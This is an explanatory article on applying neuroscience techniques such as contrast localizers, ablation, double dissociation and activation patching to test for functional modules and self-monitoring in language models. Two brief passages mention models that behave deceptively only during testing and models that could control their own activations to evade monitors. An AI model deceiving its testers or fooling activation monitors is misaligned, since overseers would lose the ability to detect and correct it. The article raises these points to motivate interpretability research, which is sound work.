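# Neuroscience methods for finding functional modules and self-monitoring in large AI models

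## Background: modules and metacognition in brains and language models

A large language model is an artificial neural network that takes in text and computes which piece of text is likely to come next. Its developers choose the layout of the network and the training procedure, but training sets the parameters, the billions or even trillions of numbers that determine what the model does. Explaining how a model works is therefore a similar problem to explaining the brain, which no one designed part by part either. Since the 1980s, researchers have exchanged ideas and methods between neuroscience and the study of artificial neural networks. Much of the recent exchange concerns whether different parts of a model specialise in different kinds of task, as regions of the human cortex do, and whether a model has any access to its own internal states.

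### How a transformer works

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that researchers at Google published in 2017. A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. The fragments need not mean anything. For example, one common tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces them with the numbers 359, 71 and 66291 (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026, *Understanding Large Language Models*). The model then looks up a vector, or list of numbers, for each token. The list is several hundred numbers long in a small model and up to tens of thousands long in a large one.

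From this point every token position has its own running vector, the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel. The stream does no computing itself. Each layer takes it as input, computes something, and adds the result back in, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the earlier layers have added. GPT-3, a model from 2020, has 96 layers. Each layer has an attention stage and then a feed-forward stage, usually called the MLP (multi-layer perceptron). If x is the stream as it enters a layer, then, leaving out some rescaling:

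- after attention, x′ = x + the sum of the outputs of all the attention heads
- after the MLP, x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

Attention heads move information between positions. For each token, a head assigns weights to that token and the ones before it, then adds a weighted mix of information from those positions to the token's stream. The head computes which positions to draw on separately from what to copy from them. Keller and Eisenmann give the example of the word "bat", whose vector may start out with features of both the animal and the sport, but lose the animal features if "baseball" appeared earlier in the text.

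The MLP works on each position separately. Its hidden elements are the model's neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream and passes it through a nonlinear function. The result, called the neuron's activation, scales a fixed vector that the layer adds back to the stream. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the computation again. Further training, called post-training, turns this next-token predictor into an assistant that answers questions.

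Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. This complicates any search for parts, because a single coordinate of the stream need not mean anything, and information may lie along a direction that mixes many coordinates. Neurons are more plausible as natural parts, since each applies its nonlinear function to its own input, but a neuron need not have only one job. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) recommend treating the choice of part (neuron, attention head, direction, whole circuit) as a hypothesis to test, which seems right, though few experiments do this.

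### What a researcher can do to a model

Most evidence about functions in the human brain comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures blood oxygen as a proxy for neural activity. In a recent study of reading, *The language network responds robustly to sentences across tasks* (Gao, Cheung and colleagues, 2026), the scanner imaged the brain every two seconds. Each voxel, or block of tissue in the image, was about two millimetres across and four thick and contained a great many neurons. The team excluded three people for moving their heads and two for drowsiness.

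A researcher can record the activation of every neuron and every coordinate of every layer in a model, at every token, and can read all the connections. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* compares this to having a perfect map of someone's brain plus an electrode on each neuron. Neuroscience-style experiments on models often record units, meaning single coordinates of a layer's output or hidden state, as the counterpart of voxels. The same prompt gives the same activations, apart from small rounding differences, and the model carries nothing over from the previous trial. A researcher can therefore change one word or one activation and attribute any difference in the output to that change.

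The researcher can also overwrite any activation in the middle of the computation. Ablation means removing or replacing the activity of chosen parts to see what the model can no longer do. It is the counterpart of a brain lesion, but lesions in people are usually large, permanent, and caused by disease, while an ablation lasts only as long as the experimenter wants. The experimenter can set the activations to zero, set them to their average, or replace them with values from a different prompt. A milder intervention, steering, adds a chosen vector to the activations. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), from Anthropic, gives an example of such editing in Claude, the company's own model. Before Claude began the second line of a rhyming couplet, it had already represented "rabbit" as the coming rhyme. When the researchers subtracted that concept, the line ended in "habit";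 when they put in "green", it ended in "green" and no longer rhymed.

In both brains and language models, the effect of disabling a part can misrepresent how much that part contributes. Hu and colleagues cite work on zebra finches in which suddenly silencing a song region disrupts singing at once, while permanent damage to the same region causes a deficit from which the birds recover. The sudden silencing disrupts downstream circuits, so its effect overstates the region's own contribution. In models, disabling a component can also understate its contribution, so an important component may show only a small effect. After researchers ablate some attention heads, later components partly compensate for the loss, by amounts that vary with the input.

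### Functional modules and four brain networks

A functional module is a part of a system that one kind of task depends on much more than other kinds do. It must be necessary for that kind of task as well as selectively active during it. Hu and colleagues review cases from vision networks where a unit's selectivity predicted poorly how much it mattered for the task, and others where interpretable units did drive behaviour. Recording activity alone cannot distinguish these cases. A module can also be spread out, for example as a set of neurons scattered over many layers of a model. Engineers build some models from separate blocks called experts, but an expert is a functional module only if it turns out to serve a particular kind of task. Standard transformers have no such built-in division, so the question is whether training produces one.

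*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) compares models with four networks of cortical areas in the human brain. Other work on models uses some of the same networks.

The language network lies mostly in the left frontal and temporal lobes and responds to language, whether people read it, hear it, see it signed or produce it. Gao and colleagues used a functional localizer, an experiment that finds brain regions by comparing responses to different conditions. They scanned 52 people reading twelve-word sentences and, for comparison, strings of pronounceable nonsense such as "gowled" and "tror". Each person did this under up to five of six instructions, which ranged from pressing a button at the end to answering a comprehension question. The contrast picked out the same voxels under all six instructions, although their exact location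 varied from person to person.

The activity of the multiple demand network, in the frontal and parietal lobes, depends more on effort than on content. It rises when people do harder arithmetic, hold back a movement, or remember eight positions in a grid instead of four. The network does not respond when people only read or listen. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, it became active once people had a task to do, whether they were given sentences or nonsense. Han and colleagues treat it as the counterpart of formal reasoning (mathematics, logic and computer code) in models.

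The theory of mind network responds when people think about what others believe, want or feel. In the false-belief task, psychologists' classic test of that ability, someone puts an object away, another person moves it in their absence, and a child has to say where the first person will look. The network also responds without words. *Differential Tracking of Linguistic vs. Mental State Content in Naturalistic Stimuli* used stories, dialogues, film clips and animations, and measured how closely brain activity rose and fell together across people following the same material. The theory of mind network tracked the non-verbal material with mental-state content more closely than the language network did.

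Areas for intuitive physics, in the upper parietal and frontal cortex, are more active when people predict how objects will behave than when they do other equally difficult tasks. *Precise functional connections between the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex and areas recruited for physical inference* gives the example of pouring water from a pitcher. People can use the pitcher's weight and shape to predict how the water will flow, and adjust their hand before it spills.

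They are not cleanly separate from the multiple demand network, though. In *Distinct and shared neural resources between processing of dynamic physical objects and spatial working memory*, Maione and Liu (2026) analysed scans of 28 adults who watched two dots that either bounced like billiard balls or chased each other like animals, and who also did easy and hard versions of a spatial memory task. The regions that preferred billiards to chasing responded just as strongly to the extra difficulty in the memory task, but regions chosen for their response to difficulty showed no strong preference for physics. Separation in the human brain is therefore a matter of degree, and sharing some machinery between physical reasoning and other effortful tasks would not by itself make a model unlike the brain.

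### Metacognition, and why self-description is weak evidence for it

Metacognition is the monitoring and control of one's own cognitive processes. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control of Their Internal Activations*, explain it with a quiz, where one process produces the answer and another produces the feeling of confidence in it. They call the process that does the task first-order and the one that evaluates it second-order. In the human brain, the two rely on distinct mechanisms. Control means acting on that evaluation. Fleming and Daw's *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making* gives the example of a child revising for an exam, who will do better with an accurate sense of how much is left to learn. The same sort of estimate can lead someone to correct a decision or think for longer.

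People use "metacognition" more loosely for language models. According to the survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), it often means only that a model rereads and revises its output. This may well improve the answer, but it requires only the text, so a model could revise someone else's draft in the same way. Monitoring in the stricter sense requires that something inside the model carries information about the model's own processing, and that this information, not just the text, affects the output.

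The best-known reason to distrust a language model's account of how it reached an answer comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024 that is now several generations old. Anthropic's researchers traced how it added 36 and 59 and found parallel paths. One estimated the sum at about 92, while another used the fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Combined, they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. Their explanation is that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people had written, but had to develop its own method for doing arithmetic without such a guide.

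The reply looks correct, but a model trained on enough textbooks would produce it whether or not any part of the network kept track of the addition. Accurate replies are also hard to interpret. Li and colleagues note that when the same model worked out the square root of 0.64, multiplied it by 5 and rounded down, its account did match the steps the researchers saw inside it. But the model's procedure may have coincided with the ordinary human explanation. To tell whether a report depends on the model's internal state, a researcher has to measure that state separately and check whether the report changes when the state does.

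### The traffic between the fields, and the reasons for it

The exchange between neuroscience and AI is older than the transformer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) goes back to Geoffrey Hinton, who showed in 1986 that networks can learn to spread a concept over many units, and Jeffrey Elman, who in 1991 traced a small network's internal state as a path through space while it processed a sentence word by word. Neuroscientists were making a similar shift, from single cells that responded to faces or oriented bars, to the information that whole populations of cells carry jointly, and later to how population activity changes over time. Hu and colleagues observe that research on vision networks in the 2010s repeated much of this sequence, including the early excitement over single interpretable units and the later finding that many of them mattered little.

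Neuroscience has also borrowed from AI. Researchers found that successive layers of vision networks correlate with successive stages of the visual cortex, and then compared language models with the brain in the same way. The usual measure, the brain score, comes from fitting a linear regression that predicts recorded brain activity from a model's activations. Tosato, Notsawo and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, object that very different designs, including older recurrent networks, all produce activations that correlate with brain activity, and that there is no agreement on which correlates best. Similar representations do not imply similar procedures, which is one argument for moving from correlation to intervention. Several recent borrowings are interventional experiments, while others look for a global workspace, a limited shared store that one theory of the brain places at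 the centre of conscious access.

Researchers give several reasons for applying neuroscience methods to AI models. One is to understand how the models work, since even complete recordings of a model do not explain it, and neuroscientists have long practice in turning recordings into explanations. Another is safety. Barez and colleagues argue that it is worth looking inside a model because behavioural tests can miss one that is deceptive during testing, though they leave open whether present methods are good enough to catch it. Metacognition might help a model make up fewer facts by monitoring its own uncertainty, but Li and colleagues warn that a model able to control its own activations might also evade monitors that read them.

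The remaining reason concerns the brain. Neural activity takes a lot of energy (the brain uses about a fifth of the body's supply), and giving each kind of task its own neurons keeps most of them inactive at any moment. Cortical specialisation may therefore be just a way to save energy. Han and colleagues argue that studying brains alone cannot settle this, because every brain has to spend energy on its activity. Nothing in a language model's training penalises active neurons, so modules in a model would show that specialisation can arise without pressure to save energy, though that pressure could still have contributed to specialisation in our brains.

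*Transforming AI models into useful model organisms* (Toneva, 2026) describes how such comparisons go wrong and how intervention can correct them. Models trained only on written text predicted activity in brain areas that process speech sounds. Longer written words tend to have more sounds, and the models represented word length. When Toneva's group removed word-length information from a model, the prediction failed.

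It is still an open question whether language models contain functional modules, meaning parts that are needed for one kind of task but largely unnecessary for others. It is also an open question whether the models monitor their own internal states in a way that can't be explained by imitating human text or rereading their own output.

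## Locating specialised units by contrasting two kinds of input

The functional localizer, which neuroscientists use to find the language network in a person's brain, needs few changes to work on a language model. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, gave models the sentences and nonsense strings that people read in the scanner, then looked for units that responded more strongly to the sentences. They then disabled those units to test whether the models needed them.

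### How the localizer works

The test material consists of 240 sentences of twelve words, such as "to the directors the problem appeared a matter of intrigue or diplomacy", and 240 strings of twelve non-words, which begin like "ot momp vo detlerence". (People in a scanner usually see only 96.) The procedure has four steps:

1. The researchers feed each item to the model on its own. Tokenizers break non-words into more pieces than ordinary words, so they cut every item to at most 12 tokens.
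2. At the last token, they record every coordinate of the residual stream as it leaves each layer. Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers and 4,096 coordinates. Each coordinate counts as a separate unit at each layer, which makes 131,072 units.
3. For each unit, they compare the size of its activation on the 240 sentences with its size on the 240 strings, using Welch's t-test.
4. They rank the units by t and keep the top k. In most of their tests k was between 0.125% and 1% of all units. For Llama 3 8B, 1% is 1,310 units.

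The statistic is t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/240 + s₂²/240), where m₁ and s₁ are the mean and standard deviation of the unit's activation size on sentences, and m₂ and s₂ are the corresponding values for non-words. A unit gets a high t if it responds more to sentences than to non-words and does so consistently across items.

### What happens when the language units are gone

AlKhamissi and colleagues localized language units in 18 models and ran the ablation tests on ten of them, none larger than 13 billion parameters. They set the chosen units to zero and scored the models on three English benchmarks. SyntaxGym and BLiMP mainly test grammar, and GLUE tests broader understanding. Each BLiMP item is a pair of sentences, and the model passes if it gives the grammatical one the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. Zeroing the most selective 0.125% of units lowered scores by 0.8 standard deviations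 (Cohen's d), compared with 0.1 for the same number of randomly chosen units. The table gives the average score over the three benchmarks, in per cent, for four of the ten models.

| Model | Units in 0.125% | Intact | 0.125% language | 0.125% random | 1% language | 1% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 46 | 69.7 | 45.4 | 69.5 | 38.2 | 60.3 |
| GPT2-XL | 96 | 71.0 | 68.9 | 70.6 | 58.0 | 68.8 |
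| LLaMA-2-7B | 163 | 72.4 | 51.6 | 72.5 | 40.4 | 70.9 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct | 163 | 77.1 | 75.4 | 76.9 | 55.9 | 76.1 |

Mistral-7B continued "The quick brown fox" with a string of "fool"s after losing the top 1% of units, but still wrote "jumps over the lazy dog" after losing a random 1%. The damage varied widely between models. Removing 46 units lowered Gemma-2B's BLiMP score to 56%, close to guessing, while LLaMA-3.1-8B lost less than two points on average after losing 163. The damage also varied within GLUE, where scores fell much more on judging whether a sentence is acceptable and whether a review is positive than on two of the inference tests.

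The team also tested whether the units behave like the brain's language areas. They used new sentences, scrambled words, "Jabberwocky" sentences (real grammar with invented content words, as in "after the bonter melivered the perlen") and scrambled non-words. The brain's language areas respond most to sentences, less to scrambled words and Jabberwocky, and least to scrambled non-words. Averaged over ten models, the language units had a similar profile. They also responded less to arithmetic, C++ code and random characters than to sentences. Randomly chosen units had a different profile.

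The match with recorded brain activity was weaker. AlKhamissi and colleagues measured how well small sets of a model's units predicted this activity. On one fMRI dataset, the language units beat random units only when the sets contained 0.0625% of the model's units or less. On another, the advantage lasted up to 0.25%. With 1% of the units, random units predicted brain activity about as well as the language units did.

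The ablation results are good evidence that the models need these units for language, but they don't establish that the models need them less for other tasks, which must also be true of a functional module. People who lose language to brain damage can often still do arithmetic, but a model that can no longer read the question fails at every task, because all its tasks are given as text. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment could not separate language from other abilities.

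### Reasoning and theory of mind

AlKhamissi and colleagues also tried localizers for two other brain networks, again with ten models. For the multiple demand network, they contrasted 100 easy sums with 100 hard ones, which used numbers between 100 and 200. They then tested the models on MATH, a set of multiple-choice mathematics questions at five levels of difficulty. If the units functioned like that network, removing them should have lowered scores most on the hardest questions. They saw this pattern in three models. One of them, Phi-3.5-Mini, fell from 40% to 32% when they removed its reasoning units, but stayed near 42% when they removed random units. Qwen2.5-3B, by contrast, fell from 49% to about 40% in both cases.

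The theory of mind localizer compares ten stories about a person with a false belief to ten about an outdated photograph, map or sign. Both sets involve a false representation, but only the first places it in someone's mind. In four models, ablating the selected units lowered accuracy on false-belief questions more than ablating random units did. LLaMA-3.1-8B fell from 81% to 65% with the selected units ablated and to 77% with random units ablated. In Qwen2.5-3B, ablating the selected units had little effect (82% to 77%), but ablating random units lowered accuracy to 47%. Because random ablation can do this much damage, small differences elsewhere are hard to interpret.

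A follow-up by some of the same researchers was less favourable to the method. In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) used the same kinds of contrast on 11 language models and 5 models that also take images, with up to 90 billion parameters. They compared removing the top 1% of units with removing random units (15 draws) or the least active 1%, on three benchmarks for theory of mind and three for mathematics. Removing the top units did not do significantly more harm than the controls on any of the six. On MATH, removing the least active units did significantly more harm than removing the top ones. Removing units picked out by the arithmetic contrast also hurt theory of mind more than removing those picked out by the theory of mind contrast. Jamaa and colleagues suspect that the stimuli are too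 narrow, and that layer outputs are too coarse a place to look. Either explanation might be right, but the result removes most of the support for reasoning and theory of mind modules found this way.

Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, responded with far more stimuli. They asked whether models use the same units for theory of mind and for pragmatic reasoning, which is working out what a speaker intends beyond the literal words, as with irony. Scans suggest that people use some of the same brain areas for both. Across 48 models, accuracy on the two kinds of test correlated at r = 0.68, and a model's theory of mind score predicted its pragmatics score better than its general language score did. Two abilities can correlate for many reasons, so the team then ran ablations.

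They built four sets of stimuli from earlier brain-imaging studies, about false beliefs, communicative intentions, economic games and moral intent, and had GPT-5 write 100 new items for each condition. In some contrasts, the target and control items are nearly identical. In one, both items describe a bargaining game in which a player means to offer half of 20 euros, a glitch changes the offer to one euro, and the other player angrily rejects it. The target item asks what the second player believes about the first, while the control item asks how much money the second player ends up with. They derived eight localizers from the four sets. Some compared all the targets pooled together with all the controls. Others were stricter and ranked each unit by its lowest t-value across every pairing of a target condition with a control condition, so that a unit could not rank highly because of one unusual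 condition.

In 20 models, the researchers zeroed at most the top 1% of units, and only those that passed a significance test. As a control, they zeroed the same number of units whose activity hardly differed between conditions. Averaged over models and localizers, zeroing the theory of mind units lowered accuracy by 0.25 in log-odds on theory of mind tests (95% credible interval 0.14 to 0.35) and by 0.30 on pragmatics tests (0.20 to 0.39). For a model near 50% accuracy, these are drops of about six and seven percentage points. But zeroing the theory of mind units lowered accuracy only slightly more than zeroing the control units did, by a further 0.06 in log-odds on theory of mind tests (0.02 to 0.11) and 0.07 on pragmatics tests (0.02 to 0.12). Most of the drop therefore seems to come from zeroing that many units at all.

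The interval for harm to general language included zero. The interval for the difference between harm to pragmatics and harm to general language also included zero (0.17, from −0.07 to 0.41), so the experiment doesn't show that these units matter more for pragmatics than for language in general. Only three of the eight localizers, two built on false beliefs and one on economic games, found units whose ablation did more harm than the controls. The communicative-intention localizers should have been the most relevant to pragmatics, but they didn't find such units, which Tsvilodub and colleagues call puzzling. Ablation also hurt entity tracking (remembering which object is in which box) about as much as it hurt theory of mind. A simple explanation is that following a false-belief story requires tracking where things are, and the shared units do that. The team considers this possible and describes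 its evidence for sharing as suggestive. Nobody has yet tested the new stimuli on people in a scanner.

### Large activations, zeroed units and selectivity without use

Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, doubt even the language result. Some units in transformers have activations up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer. Hanna and colleagues argue that a method based on differences in activation will tend to select these outliers, and that models depend on them so heavily that merely storing their values less precisely ruins performance. Activations are also seldom zero, so zeroing them gives later layers input unlike any in training, and the model may fail for reasons unrelated to language. If this argument is right, AlKhamissi and colleagues could have damaged the models' general performance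 and mistaken that for a language deficit.

Large activations alone don't get a unit selected, because multiplying all of a unit's activations by 20 multiplies the top and bottom of the t formula by 20 and leaves t unchanged. But an outlier, a unit with unusually large activations, can still be selected if it responds reliably to some difference between sentences and non-words, such as how common the tokens are. Zeroing it then does enormous damage to the model. Comparison with random units is a weak check for this problem, because a small random sample will rarely contain one of a handful of outliers. The collapse of Gemma-2B after the loss of 46 units is compatible with this explanation. AlKhamissi and colleagues did not run the fairer control of removing unselected units with equally large activations.

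Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, provide a partial answer, though they were not replying to Hanna. They used a much tighter contrast, between grammatical and ungrammatical versions of the same sentence, for each of the 67 grammatical phenomena in BLiMP, and kept the top 1% of units in seven models. To test consistency, they localized each phenomenon twice, on separate halves of the sentence pairs, and the two sets of units overlapped by 63% to 95%. They then repeated the procedure using only grammatical sentences, half of them randomly labelled "ungrammatical". If the localizer picked outliers whatever the contrast, the same units should have appeared in both halves again, but the overlap was 1%.

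Zeroing the units that the localizer selected for a phenomenon lowered accuracy on that phenomenon by 7.6 percentage points, compared with 1.7 for random units. Kryvosheieva and colleagues also replaced activations with their average, which disturbs later layers less than zeroing does, though Hanna and colleagues note that averages can be unnatural too. The drop was still larger than with random units, so the localizer does not just detect outliers. But the effect ranged from 21 points in a Gemma model to less than one in DeepSeek's, so units can be reliably selective in a model whose accuracy barely depends on them.

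The same experiment raises doubts about whether there is a single language module. No unit in any model was in the top 1% for all 67 phenomena. Different kinds of agreement, such as "the dogs bark" and "these dogs", shared many units, but many other phenomena that linguists group together shared almost none. Researchers who use a broad contrast between sentences and non-words may therefore be labelling many separate groups of units as one module.

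Ranking units by how active they are can also lead to different conclusions from ranking them by how much they affect the model's output. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) describes a search for neurons specific to English or Chinese. It first ranked neurons by activation multiplied by gradient, which estimates how much each one affects the model's prediction error. Removing the Chinese neurons hurt Chinese more than English in all 17 models, but the English neurons had a detectable preference for English in only five. When neurons were ranked by activation alone, in nine models, each language's neurons had a detectable preference for that language in seven. A researcher using only the first ranking would conclude that Chinese has reliable neurons of its own and English does not, a difference that doesn't appear with the second ranking.

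The choice of unit also matters. A layer's output mixes contributions from attention and the MLP, so *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) applies the localizer to neurons inside the MLPs. Zeroing a coordinate of the residual stream at layer 20 deletes whatever the previous 19 layers wrote there, so the damage may not reflect anything layer 20 does. All of these ablations test whether a part is necessary for the task, not whether it is sufficient. Hanna and colleagues prefer to look for circuits, small subgraphs that reproduce a model's behaviour on a task by themselves.

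### Chance findings and the dead salmon

A localizer runs one statistical test per unit, which means 131,072 tests in Llama 3 8B. Even if no unit truly responded differently to the two kinds of input, about 5% of the tests, or 6,550, would pass the usual threshold of p < 0.05. Half of those units would appear to respond more strongly to sentences, which is more than enough to fill the top 1%. Ranking the units doesn't solve this, because it produces a top 1% even when there are no real differences. The strictest common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. Here the corrected threshold is 0.05 / 131,072, or about 0.0000004, which requires a t-statistic of roughly 5.

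False positives in a model may also look more organised than expected from chance. Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so a coordinate that differs by luck at layer 12 will probably still differ at layer 13. The expected number of false positives stays the same, but they occur in runs across consecutive layers.

AlKhamissi and colleagues corrected for multiple tests when they measured how selective each layer was, but they chose the language units by taking the top of the ranking, without a correction. Chance is still a poor explanation for the language result, because the units kept their preference on new sentences and removing them did more harm than removing random units. The theory of mind localizer used ten stories per condition, so its result is much more vulnerable to chance.

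In a well-known 2009 brain imaging study, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis of the time found voxels in the fish that significantly predicted the emotional situations, because it did not correct for the number of voxels tested. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on AI models has a worse problem with such false positives. Researchers have run many of the field's methods on networks with random weights, which have learned nothing, and still obtained plausible explanations. Heat maps of the important parts of an image looked sensible, and methods for extracting concepts found interpretable ones. Even some causal methods, which intervene on the network, produced explanations.

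The paper's demonstration uses BERT, a 2018 language model, with randomised weights and 300 sentences from film reviews. An uncorrected analysis found components of the activity that correlated with whether a review was positive. Correcting for multiple tests would remove these weak correlations, as it would have for the salmon. But a probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations, also predicted sentiment better than chance, and no correction removes that result. This is probably because random weights scramble the input without erasing it, so "awful" and "wonderful" still produce different vectors that a classifier can learn to tell apart. The activations therefore contain information about sentiment that the network did nothing to produce.

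The proposed remedy is to compare a finding with what the same method gives on randomised copies of the network, instead of with chance:

1. Choose a number T that measures how good the explanation is, such as the accuracy of a probe, and compute it for the trained network.
2. Randomise the network's weights, run the entire method again, and compute T for the result. Do this B times.
3. Count the randomised networks that score at least as high as the trained one. The p-value is (1 + that count) / (B + 1).

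With 20 randomised networks the lowest possible p-value is about 0.048, and with 100 it is about 0.01. In the paper's tests with 100 copies, probes for sentiment beat guessing at every layer of the trained BERT, but did not significantly beat the randomised copies at any layer. Probes for parts of speech significantly beat the randomised copies only in the middle layers. A third test examined the well-known finding that models represent the locations of places. A probe of Pythia-160m, a small open model, explained about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude from the vectors for the place names before any layer had processed them. Random layers reduced this to about 38%, while the trained layers improved it slightly, leaving a clear gap between the two by the last layers. The model's layers had learned some geography, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

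*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this test a low bar. A network can also contain several pathways that each suffice for a task. Suppose two parts, A and B, both copy the input, and the output is on if either of them is. Keeping either part alone reproduces the behaviour, so two researchers could publish different explanations that are each correct and minimal. More data of the same kind cannot decide between them. Forcing A and B on separately while the input is off shows that both matter, but in a large model nobody knows in advance which interventions will be enough.

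Something close to a random-network control already exists for the language localizer. In *Brain-Like Language Processing via a Shallow Untrained Multihead Attention Network* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2024), much the same team had run the sentence and non-word contrast on untrained models. The selected units still predicted activity in the brain's language areas. The average correlation over five datasets was 0.24 for untrained LLaMA-2-7B and 0.18 for the trained version, and 0.15 for untrained GPT2-XL and 0.21 for the trained version. In a small untrained network that the team designed, the units also responded to the four kinds of sentence and non-word items much as the brain's language areas do. The team took this as a hint that the human language system might work like a fairly generic encoder. The results also make a brain-like response profile and a correlation with brain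 data weak evidence that training produced a language module, since neither requires training.

That leaves ablation as the main evidence. Randomising the whole network is not a useful control for ablation, because an untrained model has no language ability to lose. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests comparisons that would fit better, including shuffled labels, which Kryvosheieva and colleagues used for their overlap test, and random rotations of the residual stream, which take little compute. After a rotation, each new unit is a mixture of all the old ones. If the localizer found equally selective units among the mixtures, and removing them did equal damage, there would be no special reason to treat the original units as parts of the model.

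## Damaging task circuits to test whether functions are separate

In most of the ablations described so far, researchers damaged one set of units and tested for harm to one function. To show that two functions use separate parts, they must damage each part in turn and test both functions each time. They are looking for a double dissociation, in which damage to part A impairs function 1 but not function 2, and damage to part B impairs function 2 but not function 1.

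### Why neuroscientists look for double dissociations

*Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability* (Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues, 2026) points out that studying brain damage, unlike measuring brain activity, shows which regions a task requires.

Damage that affects only one of two functions is still hard to interpret. If a stroke leaves someone unable to follow complex sentences but still able to add, following the sentences may just be the harder task, which any damage of that size would affect first. A second patient who can follow the sentences but can't add rules this out, because a difference in difficulty would make the same task fail first in both patients.

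Even a double dissociation doesn't prove that the parts are fully separate. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (Roll, Kries and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1993 study by Plaut and Shallice in which graded damage to a small network produced a double dissociation, although the network had no separate modules. This can happen if both functions use both parts but depend on them to different degrees. The size of each effect therefore matters as well as its direction.

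### Minimal pairs and patching

To run such an experiment on a model, a researcher must first find the parts each task depends on. Two recent studies do this with minimal pairs, which are inputs that differ in one detail and have different correct answers. For example, "The keys on the table" should continue with "are", and "The key on the table" with "is". A researcher can measure the model's preference as L, the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is".

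In activation patching, the researcher runs the model on both inputs and saves the activations. They then rerun the first input, replacing one neuron's activation with its value from the second. If L falls sharply, the neuron carries information that the answer depends on.

This takes one run per neuron, and a large model has millions of them. Attribution patching estimates every neuron's effect from one run on each input and one backward pass, which computes how steeply L changes with each activation (the gradient):

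attribution = (activation on the original input − activation on the alternative input) × gradient of L

The following numbers are invented to show how it works.

| Neuron | Original ("keys") | Alternative ("key") | Difference | Gradient | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| B | 3.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.01 | 0.025 |
| C | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.08 |

Swapping neuron A's activation should lower L by about 0.50. Neuron B's activation differs just as much between plural and singular, but the output hardly depends on it. A method that compares only activations, like the language localizer, would give A and B the same score.

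The estimate assumes that L changes linearly. If a neuron's effect has levelled off at its original activation, the gradient there is close to zero and the score will be too low. Hanna and colleagues reduce this error by also computing gradients at points between the two inputs, but the scores are still better at ranking parts than at measuring their effects. Patching also misses any neuron that is equally active on both inputs, even if the model could not solve either one without it.

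Researchers can remove the information a set of neurons carries by zero or mean ablation, but this may give later layers unnatural input. Counterfactual ablation instead gives each neuron its activation from the other input in the pair, which is a value it takes in normal use. But these values are evidence for the wrong answer, so counterfactual ablation can lower accuracy much more than removing the information would.

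### Circuits for ten language tasks

Hanna and colleagues tested whether models separate formal linguistic skills, such as grammar and word forms, from functional ones, such as reasoning and recalling facts. The brain's language network handles both grammar and word meaning. A model organised the same way should use similar circuits for all the formal tasks and different circuits for the functional ones.

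They studied five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, none of which had been post-trained. The five formal tasks included subject-verb agreement, naming categories (roses are a type of flower) and forming plurals of invented words such as "trult". The five functional tasks included tracking which object is in which box and naming a country's capital.

They treated each model as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLPs. For each task, they ranked the connections by estimated effect and kept the smallest number that reproduced at least 85% of the model's performance. They measured this with faithfulness, F = (c − a) / (m − a), where:

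- m is the intact model's score
- a is its score when every activation comes from the alternative input
- c is its score when only the activations outside the circuit come from the alternative input

If m is 0.8, a is −0.6 and c is 0.59, the faithfulness is 1.19 / 1.4, or 0.85.

The circuits were small, averaging between 0.7% and 3% of a model's connections. The team measured the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of connections they shared by the number found in at least one of them. The median overlap between a formal and a functional task was 0.11. But the median between two formal tasks was only 0.15, so there was no sign of a single language circuit. The highest overlap, 0.43, was between naming a country's capital and naming the country a capital belongs to, which are almost the same task.

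Every circuit included every MLP, and most of the connections shared by all circuits ran from one MLP to another. Excluding these shared connections removed at least half of each circuit but only lowered the median overlap from 0.11 to 0.10.

A second measure, cross-task faithfulness, separated formal from functional tasks more clearly. It measures how well a model does one task when only another task's circuit is intact. The median was 0.11 between formal tasks and 0.14 between functional tasks, but only 0.01 or 0.05 across the two groups, depending on the direction. When the team clustered tasks by which circuits could solve them, the formal tasks formed their own group. This held whether the team built circuits from whole components or from single units.

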